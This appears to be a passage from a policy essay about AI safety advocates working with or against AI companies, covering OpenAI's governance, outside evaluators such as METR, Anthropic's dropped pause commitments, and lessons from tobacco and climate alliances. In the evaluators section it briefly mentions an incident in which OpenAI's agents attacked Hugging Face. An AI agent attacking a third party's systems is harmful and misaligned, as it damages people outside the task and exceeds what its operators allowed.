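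Toner, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2021, had once worked at Open Philanthropy. She and Karnofsky gave people worried about catastrophic risk a voice on the board for most of the six years before it fired Sam Altman in November 2023.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within a week, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

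The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but they could not make the decision last because they needed the staff and Microsoft to accept it. Many employees had a financial reason to reject the decision, since the crisis put in doubt a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Others may have admired Altman or resented the board's failure to explain itself, and nobody can tell how much each motive mattered.

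The board seats had not even guaranteed good information. Toner later said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She had also felt pressure to keep quiet. After she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared ChatGPT's launch unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to delay its own chatbot, Altman complained that criticism from a director carried great weight.

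These events suggest that board votes alone are not enough to control a frontier developer. They are weaker evidence about whether directors can stop a dangerous model, because a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. The staff might have reacted differently if the directors had instead published a test result and refused to release one model.

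### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later worked for the US government's institute for testing AI. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

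The committee has considerable formal power. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, it can demand safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's risk thresholds would permit a release. OpenAI must warn the attorney general before making any material change to this authority. But a commenter on Christiano's announcement argued that most of the danger of extinction comes from training models and running them internally. On that view, a committee that only blocked releases would act too late.

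The committee has also become more independent of management. Altman was a member when OpenAI appointed the computer scientist Zico Kolter to it in August 2024. Altman left the committee the next month, and Kolter became chair.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a 2026 paper in which critics assessed how the company had kept its agreements, gives OpenAI little credit for Christiano's appointment. The agreement with California required the Foundation to add one director who did not also sit on the company's board, and it appointed him about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano and Kolter are the only two such directors out of eleven. The other nine have duties to the company's investors as well as to the charity, and Christiano and Kolter would need four of them to win a majority. The paper also points out that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years.

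Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* suggests that he has kept some independence. In it, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He thought the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to make this risk acceptable. He also wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

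Some of Christiano's readers discussed how far his new role had softened his tone, and disagreed about whether the result was mild or stark. When one of them asked, he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard non-disparagement agreement when he left the company, and said he owned no shares in it. He had never addressed the agreement in public before. A commenter who had also been affiliated with OpenAI wrote that the connection had led safety researchers, "including both Paul and myself", to behave with low integrity, and that companies had "heavily captured" the field of AI safety.

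The government also lost Christiano's help with work he knows especially well. He remained a senior technical adviser at its testing institute, but he had to withdraw from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Christiano formally shares real power as well as responsibility. Outsiders will learn more about his power in practice if the committee blocks a release that management wants, or if OpenAI releases a model over his objections and he decides whether to resign. OpenAI halted the rollout of a model later in September, but the timing alone does not show that the committee was involved.

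### Outside evaluators

METR began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. It tests what models can do without human help, for instance by measuring the length of the software tasks they can complete. Developers give METR access under voluntary agreements, sometimes before a model's release. An evaluator with the same access as a customer can see only a model's answers, but a developer may also share records of the model's reasoning or let the evaluator question staff.

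METR accepts free model access and computing credits from developers, but has refused payment for its evaluations. A company that dislikes the results therefore has no fee to withhold, but it could still withdraw access, and companies sometimes attach conditions to that access. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this in the report and said it had not given any company the right to approve its other published reports.

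Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models under voluntary agreements. Taxpayers fund the institutes, so they don't need money from developers or philanthropists. They still need the developers' consent to run tests, and a new government can change what they look for.

Many critics think the private evaluators are too close to the companies. Olson reported that safety research organisations often employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, accept free use of developers' models and take money from funders focused on existential risk. METR evaluated the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic has suggested METR as one of its embedded evaluators. Sceptics in the industry told Olson that METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors.

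METR can reply that it takes no fees, publishes its methods and reveals the conditions it accepts. Free tokens are also less tempting than cash, since an evaluator needs them mainly to run the tests. Some of METR's staff used to work for companies that build frontier models, but few people without that experience know how to test them. These replies answer the charge that companies buy METR's conclusions, but METR still needs access, and old friendships can still influence its staff. A competitor might reasonably object to an evaluator whose staff know its rival much better.

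Universities would not be an easy alternative. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite research finding that most computer science faculty had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. They also examine an article in which seventeen academics urged legislators to demand strong evidence before regulating AI. Five of the seventeen had ties to companies, including Meta, that the article did not disclose. The academics later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which.

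An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are hired strongly affects what they report. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which one mattered most. AI evaluations are also harder to recheck than pollution readings. But a law could apply the same idea by requiring developers to give access to evaluators they had not chosen, which would weaken a company's power to punish an unwelcome report.

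### What people do by leaving

Advocates who cannot change an organisation from inside can leave and stop lending it their reputation. Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. Large technology companies had founded the partnership in 2016 to discuss good practice with researchers and campaigners. Access Now said it had found no sign that the partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, which the partnership did not support.

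Access Now had chosen to join the partnership, so its complaint carried more weight than the same complaint from a group that had always refused. A legislator can treat a member's departure like an unexpected objection from a friendly adviser. But the departure did the companies little harm, because the partnership kept many other non-profit members and could still present itself as a forum for both sides.

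Resignations by researchers have sometimes put more pressure on companies. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Less than two weeks later, OpenAI set up the safety committee that Christiano later joined. The company may have planned it already, but the departures gave it a reason to hurry. Leike went on to work at another AI company, Anthropic.

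In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI (Fortune, 2026), and criticised both companies. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had largely avoided such public rebukes until then.

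Coxon's account is informative about Anthropic because he worked there and understood its reasoning, but it is only one former employee's view. People who disagree with a company are the most likely to leave, and those who stay may be satisfied, silent or trying to change it. Some speak out without leaving, as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did in July, although nearly a quarter of those who had signed by late July withheld their names.

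### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic is a large test of the case for working inside the industry. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. For most of its history, Anthropic counted that community among its closest allies. The alliance rested partly on Anthropic's promise, in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

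In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the world could end up less safe. That may be true, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when its promise to stop alone had value because keeping it might require a sacrifice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported that the company had removed "a Core Safety Commitment". Heidy Khlaaf is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said that the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, and that Anthropic was now dropping its "veneer of safety".

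The Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the center charged that Anthropic warned about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, had abandoned its commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

The signers had different reasons to object. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the leaders of PauseAI fear that companies like Anthropic will cause human extinction. Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of Humane Intelligence, has worked mainly on present harms such as bias. Mary Rasenberger runs the Authors Guild, whose members object to companies training models on their books. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and the accelerationist Guillaume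 Verdon wants faster development. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in a statement quoted by Constantin that the signers disagreed about nearly everything else, but all saw a danger in a company persuading itself that its power serves everyone.

Some signers also had something to gain. Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company, and Hugging Face could benefit if customers came to distrust closed developers. A legislator should treat their signatures with the same caution as Anthropic's endorsements. The names displayed on the statement's website do not include Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, or the leaders of Encode and the Secure AI Project, which worked with Anthropic on SB 53. They may have disagreed or not been asked. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) said the center had "joined" the coalition, which understates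 its role as organiser, although the statement's website did give the center's contact addresses.

The evidence for the charges is uneven. Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but the statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is hard to defend, since newspapers and the center's own newsletter covered the change. The statement also gives no example of a model that the old policy would have blocked but the new one allowed. Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047 shows that it tried to narrow a safety bill, but not whether the changes it sought were self-serving. The charge of racing is easier to support, because Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic accelerates the field by staying ahead.

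Soares made a more demanding argument under his username, So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He was unsure whether anyone could justify building a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he was confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. By this standard, Amodei's calls for legislation count in Anthropic's favour, and playing down the danger counts against the company. Soares accused Amodei of having played down the danger during a television interview in September. Asked whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and suggested that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon promptly denied this.

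Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic has a better reputation for safety than its rivals, but if that reputation attracts talented researchers who would otherwise have refused to build frontier models, the company could speed up the race even while behaving more carefully than anyone else in it. To tell whether it does, an observer would need to know what those researchers would have done instead and what its rivals would have done without Anthropic's example.

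In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety", in which it would show that careful development could succeed commercially and make companies compete to be safe. Other developers did publish safety policies after Anthropic's, which supports this answer, but employees and governments were also pressing them to do so. Anthropic has since removed the part of its own policy that would have been hardest to copy.

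Anthropic can also point to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors and whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in it. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, directors appointed by the trust became a majority in April 2026. NPR reported that the seven founders could dissolve the trust if they all agreed and a majority of voting shareholders supported them, so one dissenting founder could prevent this. But Tallarita warned that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees could together neutralise the trust, much as OpenAI's staff overcame its board in 2023.

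Amodei answered the critics on the day the shares began trading, promising that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would not give in to business or political pressure. The 2023 policy had set conditions under which the company would have to stop, whereas the new promise lets Anthropic decide when it is confident enough to continue.

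## What alliances over tobacco and climate achieved

Nobody yet knows whether working with Anthropic has helped or hurt AI safety. Campaigners against smoking and climate change made similar deals with industry years ago, and enough time has passed to judge the results.

### The tobacco deal of 1997

By early 1997, dozens of states were suing American cigarette companies for the cost of treating sick smokers, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was trying to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. The companies began secret talks with state attorneys general and private lawyers. Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids took part as a health advocate.

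In June the negotiators announced a deal under which the companies would pay $368 billion over 25 years, limit their advertising and accept FDA regulation. In return the companies wanted protection from class actions and from punitive damages for past conduct. Only Congress could grant that protection.

The deal divided the health groups. Its defenders thought FDA powers and advertising limits would save lives that lawsuits might never save. C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, led a committee that opposed legal protection for the companies. Many advocates also resented learning about the talks from newspapers. The health groups soon formed two rival coalitions. ENACT wanted a comprehensive law, while Save Lives, Not Tobacco rejected any concession on lawsuits.

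In 1998 Senator John McCain introduced a tougher bill that raised the payments to $516 billion, and senators stripped out its remaining limit on damages. Tobacco companies withdrew their support and spent about $40 million on ads against it. In June the bill won 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 it needed to proceed. That November, 46 states settled with the companies for $206 billion over 25 years, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's internal documents.

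| | Proposed deal, 1997 | State settlement, 1998 | Federal law, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments by the companies | $368 billion over 25 years | $206 billion over 25 years | Annual fees to cover the cost of regulation |
| FDA regulation | Yes, but the agency could not remove all nicotine for at least 12 years | None | Yes, but the agency may not remove all nicotine |
| Protection from smokers' lawsuits | No class actions, and no punitive damages for past conduct | None | None |

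Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* pointed out that the states got much less money in 1998 than they would have under the 1997 deal. The gap is smaller than it looks because four other states had settled separately for about $40 billion. Even so, rejecting the deal cost the public more than $100 billion in payments and delayed FDA regulation by twelve years.

The advocates who rejected the deal could reply that Congress eventually gave the FDA its powers without protecting the companies from lawsuits. The federal government also sued the companies for racketeering in 1999 and won in 2006. How many people died because of the delay depends on what the FDA would have done with its powers in 1997. The agency has been slow to use them since 2009, so an earlier law might have achieved less than its supporters hoped.

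### Philip Morris and the law of 2009

The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the FDA had no authority over tobacco. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, then supported a law to give the agency that authority. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes the resulting bill as a compromise between the company and health groups that thought they could not win without Philip Morris. The Senate passed a version in 2004, but the House rejected it. In June 2009 the Senate passed a new version by 79 votes to 17, and the House passed it by 307 to 97.

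The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act let the FDA set standards for tobacco products, reduce their nicotine and review new ones before sale. It banned many flavourings, restricted marketing to young people and required large picture warnings on packets. It also gave back to the states much of the power to regulate tobacco advertising that Congress had taken from them in 1965.

Philip Morris and its allies won several concessions. The FDA may not ban cigarettes or require a prescription for them, and the ban on flavourings exempted menthol. States may not set their own product standards, except for fire safety. Tobacco manufacturers and growers got three non-voting seats on the committee that advises the agency. Glantz and colleagues did not think every concession was harmful, but they objected most to the industry's seats on the committee, the limits on state standards and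 the chance for companies to advertise their products as "FDA regulated".

Internal documents that lawsuits forced the companies to release help explain what Philip Morris wanted. In 1996 it began Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan to restore its reputation and political influence. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, concluded that support for FDA regulation let the company present itself as a responsible maker of risky products, and might protect it in court. The company's research had found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes could be safe, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation enhance its image* (2005).

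A lawyer for Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, was open about the first of these motives. Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire* quoted the lawyer, who hoped that supporting the law would "solidify Philip Morris USA's reputation" as the most responsible manufacturer. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing*, a page by opponents of the bill, claimed that Project Sunrise also aimed to divide health advocates, and that the bill was doing so. The advocates did divide, but they had already split in 1997 without a plan from Philip Morris.

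### Whether the law protected the market leader

Philip Morris's rivals opposed the bill and said its restrictions would lock in Philip Morris's market share, according to the Associated Press' *Congress passes historic tobacco bill*. Philip Morris had 50.4% of the US cigarette market in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds, the second-largest company, called the bill the most anti-competitive that Congress had passed in decades. Products already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market without review, but new ones needed the FDA's permission, so a smaller company would find it harder to win customers by introducing or advertising a new cigarette.

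The cost of the FDA's work did not add to Philip Morris's advantage. Congress expected to charge the industry $235 million in 2010, rising to $712 million in 2019, but each company pays according to its market share, so Philip Morris pays the most. Its fees rise with its market share, unlike the fixed compliance costs of an AI developer, which are tiny beside its revenue.

Philip Morris's market share stayed close to half for about a decade after the law and then slipped to around 46% by 2024, according to Altria's reports to investors. This is evidence against the idea that the law let the leader take over the market. The first decade fits the rivals' prediction that the law would preserve the leader's share, but the share had also been about half for years before the law, so it might have stayed there anyway.

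The strongest new competition came from e-cigarette makers outside the cigarette business. The FDA did not extend its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes until 2016, by which time many smokers had switched. Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35% of the e-cigarette maker Juul in 2018 and had lost almost all of that money by 2023. A rule that protects a market leader from existing rivals may not protect it from products that legislators did not foresee.

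Smoking fell sharply after 2009. Federal surveys found that 20.6% of American adults smoked that year, almost the same as in 2005, but only 11.5% did in 2021. The law probably contributed by limiting flavours and youth marketing. But Congress had also raised the cigarette tax by 62 cents a packet two months before passing it. E-cigarettes, state laws and a national advertising campaign encouraged people to stop too, so the alliance with Philip Morris can't be credited with most of the decline.

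Some of the law's main promises took much longer. The FDA proposed picture warnings in 2011, but cigarette companies sued and a court struck them down the next year. The agency issued new ones in 2020, and companies were still delaying them with lawsuits in December 2022, as *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* recounts. Philip Morris, which had supported the law, stayed out of the first lawsuit but sued over the later warnings. The FDA did not propose a ban on menthol cigarettes until 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew that proposal in January 2025.

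### Whether health groups could have won more

Glantz and colleagues thought the advocates could have won a bill without the industry's seats. Advocates had negotiated its basic terms when they expected Republicans to dominate Washington for years. By 2009 Democrats controlled Congress and the White House, and an appeals court had just upheld the racketeering judgment against the industry, yet the advocates did not use their stronger position to demand the seats' removal. The bill passed by large majorities, with 19 more votes than it needed in the Senate, which supports this argument, but some senators may have voted for it only because of the compromise. Glantz had campaigned against the industry for decades, and Eubanks had led the government's racketeering case, so both were firmly on one side of this dispute.

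In a 1965 compromise, health advocates got a warning on cigarette packets, but the same law stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising. That restriction lasted 44 years, and the warnings helped companies argue in court that smokers had known the risk. In 1970 advocates and companies agreed to remove cigarette advertisements from television and radio. Broadcasters had been required to run free anti-smoking messages in reply to those advertisements, so the messages ended as well. By contrast, Congress began to ban smoking on flights in 1988 despite fierce opposition from the industry.

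The ban on smoking on flights shows that advocates can sometimes win without a deal with tobacco companies. But it was a narrower demand than regulating a whole industry, and passengers and flight attendants benefited immediately. An AI safety group could reasonably refuse to compromise on a popular rule about one use of AI and still need allies to pass a general law.

### The US Climate Action Partnership

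Environmentalists tried a much more organised alliance with business. In January 2007 the heads of more than two dozen large companies and several environmental groups launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). Its members included the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and Duke Energy, a large user of coal. They wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total greenhouse gas emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit.

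The climate alliance had a good precedent. The Environmental Defense Fund had worked with an electricity executive and a Republican White House on a cap-and-trade system for the pollution that causes acid rain. Congress adopted it in 1990, and emissions fell further and more cheaply than expected.

*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) describes what happened next. Each USCAP member paid $100,000 a year and sent its chief executive to long negotiations over targets and permits. The partners published a detailed blueprint in January 2009. In June the House voted 219 to 212 to pass the Waxman-Markey bill, which followed the blueprint closely. The partners had proposed cutting emissions to between 14% and 20% below their 2005 level by 2020, and the bill required 17%. Both called for a 42% cut by 2030. The bill would also have given companies most of the permits free at first, which many environmentalists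 opposed.

The bill then stalled in the Senate, where it needed 60 votes. The partners had expected business support to bring in Republicans, but by the end no Republican senator would vote for any version. BP, ConocoPhillips and the machinery maker Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010. In July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill without holding a vote.

Environmental groups had split long before that. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and 350.org thought the partnership conceded too much to polluters. They were especially angry in the spring of 2010, when Senate negotiators offered to take away the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate greenhouse gases under existing law. Because the bill failed, the agency kept that power and later used it to regulate cars and power plants.

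### Skocpol's diagnosis and the replies

Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, blamed the failure partly on the partners' unequal positions. A company could help write a favourable bill through USCAP and also belong to a trade association that lobbied against it. The environmental groups had committed themselves to the partnership with no alternative, and they needed a law more than the companies did, so they kept making concessions.

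She also thought the alliance lacked support outside Washington. Its allies spent tens of millions of dollars on vague advertisements about jobs and clean energy. In May 2009 only 24% of Americans told a pollster they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents said more simply that the bill was a tax that would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

Skocpol compared this with the campaign for President Obama's health reform, which Congress passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, spent $47 million over two years and organised local groups to press members of Congress for a stronger bill, including a public insurance plan. When Congress dropped that plan, the coalition kept campaigning for the rest of the bill. Climate campaigners had no group that demanded more than the insiders but still supported their bill at the end. Skocpol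 also criticised the left-wing environmental groups for this, because they never asked whether they could have helped to pass a basic law and strengthen it later.

Her comparison has weaknesses. Health reform had been a Democratic priority for decades, while cap and trade divided Democrats from coal and oil states. The Senate had also rejected climate bills in 2003, 2005 and 2008, none of which won more than 48 votes. Local campaigning might have persuaded some hesitant Democrats, but it is harder to see how it would have persuaded Republicans whose voters strongly opposed the bill.

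Skocpol's critics put more weight on bad luck. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* argued that if the Senate had not had its 60-vote rule, or if the recession had come at another time, the bill would have passed and everyone would have praised USCAP's strategy. This is plausible, but the Senate never voted, so nobody knows whether the bill had even 50 supporters. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben, in Grist's *Beyond baby steps analyzing the cap and trade flop*, agreed with much of Skocpol's account but thought the insider route had been "worth a try".

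David Yarnold, a former executive at the Environmental Defense Fund, defended the concessions more bluntly. In *Answering For Taking a Driller's Cash* (Barringer, 2012), he asked critics whether they would rather have had tough climate legislation or what they eventually got, which he said was nothing. But the partnership made the concessions and still didn't win the votes they were meant to win, which weakens his point.

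Congress passed a large climate law in 2022 without a single Republican vote. The law relied on subsidies instead of a cap on emissions, and Democrats used a budget procedure that needed only a simple majority. This suggests that by then an alliance with business was not essential to passing a climate law. But Republicans repealed many of the subsidies in 2025, so a law with support from only one party may not last.

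### The Sierra Club and Chesapeake Energy

While USCAP was bargaining over a bill, the Sierra Club, one of America's oldest and largest environmental groups, was campaigning to close coal-fired power plants. Between 2007 and 2010 it accepted about $26 million for its Beyond Coal campaign from people and subsidiaries connected with Chesapeake Energy, a large natural gas company, and kept the source secret. Most of the money came from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon.

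Both sides wanted power companies to burn less coal, the campaigners because gas produces much less carbon dioxide when burned, and McClendon's company because gas was coal's main competitor. McClendon later told shareholders that he had no regrets, because the demand that coal lost would go to gas. This resembled the pattern of bootleggers and Baptists, except that the moral campaigners knew who was paying them.

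Time's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* revealed the gifts in February 2012. Carl Pope, the Club's executive director for most of the period, had praised gas as the cleanest fossil fuel and toured with McClendon in 2009 to promote it. His successor, Michael Brune, told Time that the money came with no strings attached. Pope had said of the Club's finances in general, in the Los Angeles Times' *Sierra Club leader departs amid discontent over group’s direction*, that falling individual donations had made it more reliant on "money that came with strings".

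The most damaging evidence against the Club concerns its branch in New York State. Companies there wanted to extract gas by fracking (forcing liquid into rock at high pressure), and residents feared for their water. In October 2009 the branch passed a resolution calling for a ban. Burger (2012), who helped lead its gas campaign, writes in *Fracking* that national staff told members not to speak publicly about the resolution. Burger suspected that money explained the staff's resistance.

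The timing fits Burger's suspicion but does not prove it. Other environmentalists, including Robert F. Kennedy Jr., promoted gas as a replacement for coal at the time, and the Club had its own reasons to do so. It became more critical of gas soon after Brune arrived in March 2010, several months before its board ended the gifts. The donations may have helped staff ignore the branch for longer, but they did not stop the Club from changing its position.

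Brune said that ending the relationship meant turning down another $30 million, about a quarter of the Club's annual budget, and the Club had to cut staff. When the funding later became public, members were outraged, and the biologist and writer Sandra Steingraber broke with the Club in an open letter. In *Breaking Sierra Club* (Steingraber, 2012), she told its leaders to apologise to people living near gas wells and to pay the groups fighting fracking. Corporate Crime Reporter accused the Club of having misled members about the money only days before the news came out.

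It is harder to establish how much the Club lost in donations. Income from dues and donations fell from $56 million to $39 million in a single year, but this happened before the disclosure, and Barringer attributes it to the recession. The Club also kept a $50 million pledge for Beyond Coal that the mayor of New York, Michael Bloomberg, had publicly announced in 2011.

Coal's share of American electricity fell from about half in 2007 to 16% in 2023, while the share from gas roughly doubled. Cheap gas caused much of this, so the campaign does not deserve all the credit, but Chesapeake's money did pay for work towards a goal that the Club largely achieved. The Club could have accepted the gifts openly in 2007. It would have lost some supporters, as the Environmental Working Group lost publicity for its asbestos research when it disclosed money from trial lawyers. But members could have judged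 Pope's praise of gas knowing about the gifts, and nobody could have accused the Club five years later of deceiving them.

### How extreme groups affect moderate ones

Groups that refuse to compromise can affect how the public sees those that do. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. It is positive when an extreme group makes a moderate one look reasonable, and negative when people blame the moderates for what the extremists do. In an early study, Herbert Haines found that donations to moderate American civil rights groups grew as more militant ones became prominent in the 1960s. But moderates may gain support for other reasons, and their success may drive frustrated rivals to extremes, so we cannot tell from history alone whether the radicals caused the gains.

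Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effect in two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 Americans, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, read about an invented animal rights group. The researchers randomly varied the group's aim (better treatment of farm animals or a complete end to eating them) and its tactics (peaceful marches or actions such as blocking offices and throwing animal blood in the street). Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

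The second experiment repeated the design with 1,656 people and two climate groups. The extreme version of the first group either wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, or damaged companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars.

| Rating of the moderate group | Other group used moderate tactics | Other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
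| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Radical tactics slightly raised support for the moderate group in both experiments, by about 0.14 of a standard deviation each time. A radical aim made no significant difference to support. Radical tactics also reduced support for the groups that used them. Support for the animal rights group, for example, fell from 3.94 to 2.99.

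Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups one after the other and could easily compare them. Over a longer period, people might confuse the groups, especially if opponents insisted that they were the same. Other evidence is mixed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues used invented news stories about protests in Britain and the United States. A radical group raised support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one it only lowered support for the radicals. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff in which extreme protests made people identify less with a movement.

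If the result about aims applies to AI, a group that peacefully demands a ban on superintelligence will not by itself make people more supportive of a group that wants audits. But these experiments measured public opinion, and a group with stricter demands may also affect how companies negotiate. Cigarette companies began to negotiate in 1997 because states were suing them, not because health groups had been friendly. Senator Sanders's campaign to outlaw the most advanced AI could similarly make Anthropic and its competitors more willing to accept a milder law.

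### How far the comparison with AI holds

Partners in AI coalitions are just as unequal as those in USCAP. OpenAI could work with Common Sense Media on children's safety while its president financed a campaign against state AI rules, but Common Sense Media could not easily campaign against its own ballot measure. Advocates also have reason to be careful about pre-emption, because in 1965 Congress replaced state regulation of cigarette advertising with a weak federal standard. If it did the same with state AI laws, advocates might need decades to undo the change.

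The evidence of harm was much stronger for tobacco than it is for AI. By 2009 scientists had known for decades that smoking caused cancer, and it was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. Health groups could therefore say what the public interest required without relying on Philip Morris. Some harms from AI are also well documented, but an AI catastrophe is still a forecast, and experts disagree about how likely it is and what would prevent it. Legislators therefore need AI developers' knowledge more than they needed the cigarette companies', which makes cooperation more useful and capture harder to detect.

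Tobacco-control and AI safety advocates also have different goals. No safe cigarette exists, and most health groups want the industry to shrink until almost nobody smokes. Most AI safety groups want developers to build useful systems more carefully, so they have more in common with the companies. But for groups such as PauseAI that want frontier development to stop, an alliance with Anthropic would look much more like a health group's alliance with Philip Morris.

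AI companies' leaders have also been far more open about the danger of their product than tobacco executives were. Cigarette companies routinely denied through the 1980s that nicotine was addictive, and the appeals court found in 2009 that they had made false statements "with intent to deceive". Philip Morris partly conceded that nicotine was addictive in October 1997, after heavy legal losses, and its executives expected the admission to help the company. Amodei, by contrast, was warning about AI before he co-founded Anthropic.

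Advocates can quote these warnings without proving that anyone lied. But a warning can also protect the company that gives it, as cigarette labels did in court. An AI company might argue that it had warned everyone. That defence would be weaker than the cigarette companies', because smokers choose to smoke, while an AI system can harm people who never used it.

The most important difference between tobacco and AI may be time. Many smokers died because of the 1965 compromise, but health groups could still correct parts of it in 2009. If Amodei is right that dangerous swarms of AI agents could be months away, safety advocates may not get a chance to fix a weak law later, though they would also have less time to hold out for a strong one.

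## How to judge whether an alliance is worth its cost

Health groups and environmentalists learned what their alliances had achieved only years later, but an AI safety group has to decide whether to form one while a company is waiting for an answer. The group can borrow from the rules that governments, an international agency and several non-profits have written for dealing with industry. These rules disagree, mainly about whether to manage contact with companies or refuse it.

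### Refusing contact

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco-control treaty obliges governments to protect their health policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". In 2008, the countries in the treaty agreed on detailed guidelines, which appear in WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013). Under these guidelines, officials should deal with tobacco companies only to the extent strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public whenever possible. They should turn down partnerships, voluntary agreements and any bill that a tobacco company drafted or helped to draft. They should also keep the industry's employees off committees that set health policy.

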